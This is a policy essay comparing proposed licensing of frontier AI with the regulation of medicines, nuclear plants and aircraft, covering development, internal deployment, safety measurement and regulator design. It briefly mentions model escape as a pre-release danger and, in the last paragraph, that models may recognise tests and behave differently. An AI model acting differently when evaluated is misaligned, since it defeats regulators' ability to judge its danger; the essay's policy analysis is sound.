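*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on aviation's certification of finished products, drug regulation's control over each stage of development, and nuclear power's built-in accident prevention. The table pairs each permission with its nearest equivalent in AI.

| AI stage | Medicines | Nuclear plants | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware licence | Factory inspections; a weak match | Construction permit and control of fuel | Production certificate; a weak match |
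| Development licence | Clearance for human trials, then three phases | Construction permit | Agreed list of rules; experimental certificates for prototypes |
| Internal deployment | No close equivalent | Operating licence, needed even if the owner sells no power | Experimental certificate, needed even for the company's own flights |
| Deployment licence | Approval to sell | No close equivalent, since customers buy electricity and not reactors | Type certificate, then a certificate for each aircraft |
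| Permission for businesses that use the model | Licences for doctors and pharmacists | Licences for control-room staff | Airline's certificate |
| After release | Reports of side effects, further trials, recalls | Resident inspectors, shutdown orders | Orders to fix a fault, grounding |

Aircraft production certificates offer little guidance for licensing AI because model weights are easy to copy exactly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts, even though the approved design was sound. Copying a model does not introduce defects of this kind, and an inspector can check a copy by comparing its hash with that of the approved version.

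Nuclear law is the best precedent for licensing internal deployment, because an owner needs a licence to run a reactor, whatever they do with the power. A similar AI law would require a company to get permission to run a sufficiently dangerous model, even if the company never released it.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval work. Officials can identify the product and the company, measure the risks, and find out whether someone is developing or testing a drug. The table below compares the three industries with frontier AI on these and similar points.

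| Question | Medicines | Nuclear plants | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the product stay the same? | Yes | Mostly; major changes need approval | Mostly; major changes need approval | Weights can, but tools and further training change what a model can do |
| Is there an accepted measure of safety? | Trial results agreed in advance | Estimated chance of damage to the core | Chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour | No |
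| Can anyone contain a failure? | By recall, for patients not yet harmed | Usually, by a containment building | By grounding the fleet | On the developer's servers, but not once weights are public |
| Does danger come before sale? | For trial volunteers | From the first loading of fuel | For test crews and people below | Yes, through theft, escape and internal use |
| How many applicants are there? | Thousands of trial applications a year; about 65 final decisions on novel drugs | A few | A few | Perhaps 5 to 10 companies with dozens of models |
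| How fast does the technology change? | Over years | Over decades | Over years | Over months |

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so doctors can combine evidence from thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this is much harder with AI, because users and other companies can alter a model or build software around it. An incident involving one version may be weak evidence about the next. Aircraft are a closer comparison, because airlines and manufacturers modify them throughout their lives, and aviation rules already specify which changes need new approval.

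**Measuring safety.** An airliner's systems must be reliable enough that a catastrophic failure is expected less than once in about a billion flight hours. Showing this through flights alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers instead calculate it from the known failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. The 737 MAX's flight-control program used only one sensor, so it lacked this protection. An AI model's weights do not divide into parts with known failure rates, so developers cannot yet do a similar calculation.

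Carpenter and Ezell also see a deeper problem, which is that some of AI's possible harms may not have occurred to anyone. They give the example of the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Drug reviewers, by contrast, know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have decades of data on how often it happens. But Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI. The FDA's methods developed alongside pharmacology, and cancer researchers helped create its system of phased trials. An AI regulator could begin with dangers that people already understand fairly well, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and add others as the science improved.

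The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* argues that approval works best for particular uses of AI. A regulator can test whether a program detects breast cancer, but cannot list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), based on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, recommends requiring approval for general-purpose models before they reach the market, and further approval for their high-risk uses. According to the paper, these models are at least as complex as the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices, and more novel.

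For the harms that frontier licensing targets, the Ada Lovelace Institute has the better argument. Someone making a nerve agent will not apply for permission, as a hospital would to use a diagnostic tool, so officials can stop that person only by controlling the general model. For errors in medicine or hiring, the AI Now Institute's approach works better, because the harm depends on how an organisation uses the model.

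In *Lessons from the FDA Model*, the AI Now Institute also wants regulators to check whether AI products work, as the FDA has done since 1962. This makes sense for a cancer detector, whose buyers cannot easily check its accuracy. It would be a poor condition for licensing a general model, because officials would have to judge thousands of uses, and customers soon find out for themselves whether the model helps with most of them. The exception is a developer's claim about its safeguards, which the regulator would have to test anyway.

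A drug that fails its trials usually sits on a shelf and harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with an abandoned AI model, which someone could still steal or copy, and ask whether large training runs and data centres should need approval too. Drug approval is a poor guide to these earlier licences because an AI model may be dangerous before its release. Nuclear plants need permission to operate before the first fuel is loaded, and so before an accident could release much radiation. AI training has no comparable physical step to mark when a model becomes dangerous.

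Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in industries with few firms, such as frontier AI. Drug companies also have a strong reason to cooperate with the FDA, because most of their future profit depends on products they have not yet submitted. AI developers would have the same reason, since they earn much of their revenue from their newest models. But drug regulation gets a lot of outside help. Hospitals and doctors take part in trials, and insurers rarely pay for unapproved medicines. An AI company can train and test a model without involving any outsider except perhaps its cloud provider. An AI law could require cloud companies to check licences and encourage insurers and large customers to ask for them.

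A review of 10 to 12 months is tolerable for a drug that will be on sale for decades, but it would be far too long for an AI model. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average in early 2026. If that gap held, an American model held back for a year would come out about eight months after an equally capable open-weight one. Mark and Scher likewise warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues for giving cybersecurity defenders early access to powerful models, and for voluntary testing over an approval requirement. Drug law already allows early access while keeping the approval requirement. Seriously ill patients can ask for a drug that is still in trials, and the FDA allows nearly all of these requests. A licensing law could similarly let approved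 defenders use a model while officials finished testing it.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

Agreeing on the tests beforehand would be one of the easiest features to adopt. Drug companies and the FDA agree on what a trial will measure before it begins, which makes it harder for a company to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. An AI developer could register its tests of dangerous abilities, and the results that would count as failing, before it finished training a model. If the model showed an ability that the agreed tests did not cover, officials could add a requirement for that model without rewriting the law, as the FAA does for aircraft through special conditions.

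Aviation also has a good way to learn from near misses. Since 1976 pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not issue or withdraw their licences. Those who do usually avoid a penalty for accidental violations. A third body investigates accidents and can criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer. An AI regulator that both granted licences and investigated incidents would have a reason to play down its own mistakes.

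Regulators in the other industries also need large budgets and staffs. The FDA had a budget of about $8 billion in 2023, around half of it from company fees, though it also oversees food and many other products. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that Britain's nuclear regulator had about 700 staff and its civil aviation regulator more than 1,000. The AI licensing authority estimated earlier would have only about 280, even though it would oversee a technology that changes much faster.

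AI has no common measure of danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into categories and health officials classify laboratories that handle germs. Each level would have its own safeguards, and the agencies would publish the scale within six months. The nuclear categories depend largely on how much radioactive material a site holds, which inspectors can measure. An AI scale would depend on tests, and models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Officials could therefore define the levels and still be unsure which one a new model belonged to.
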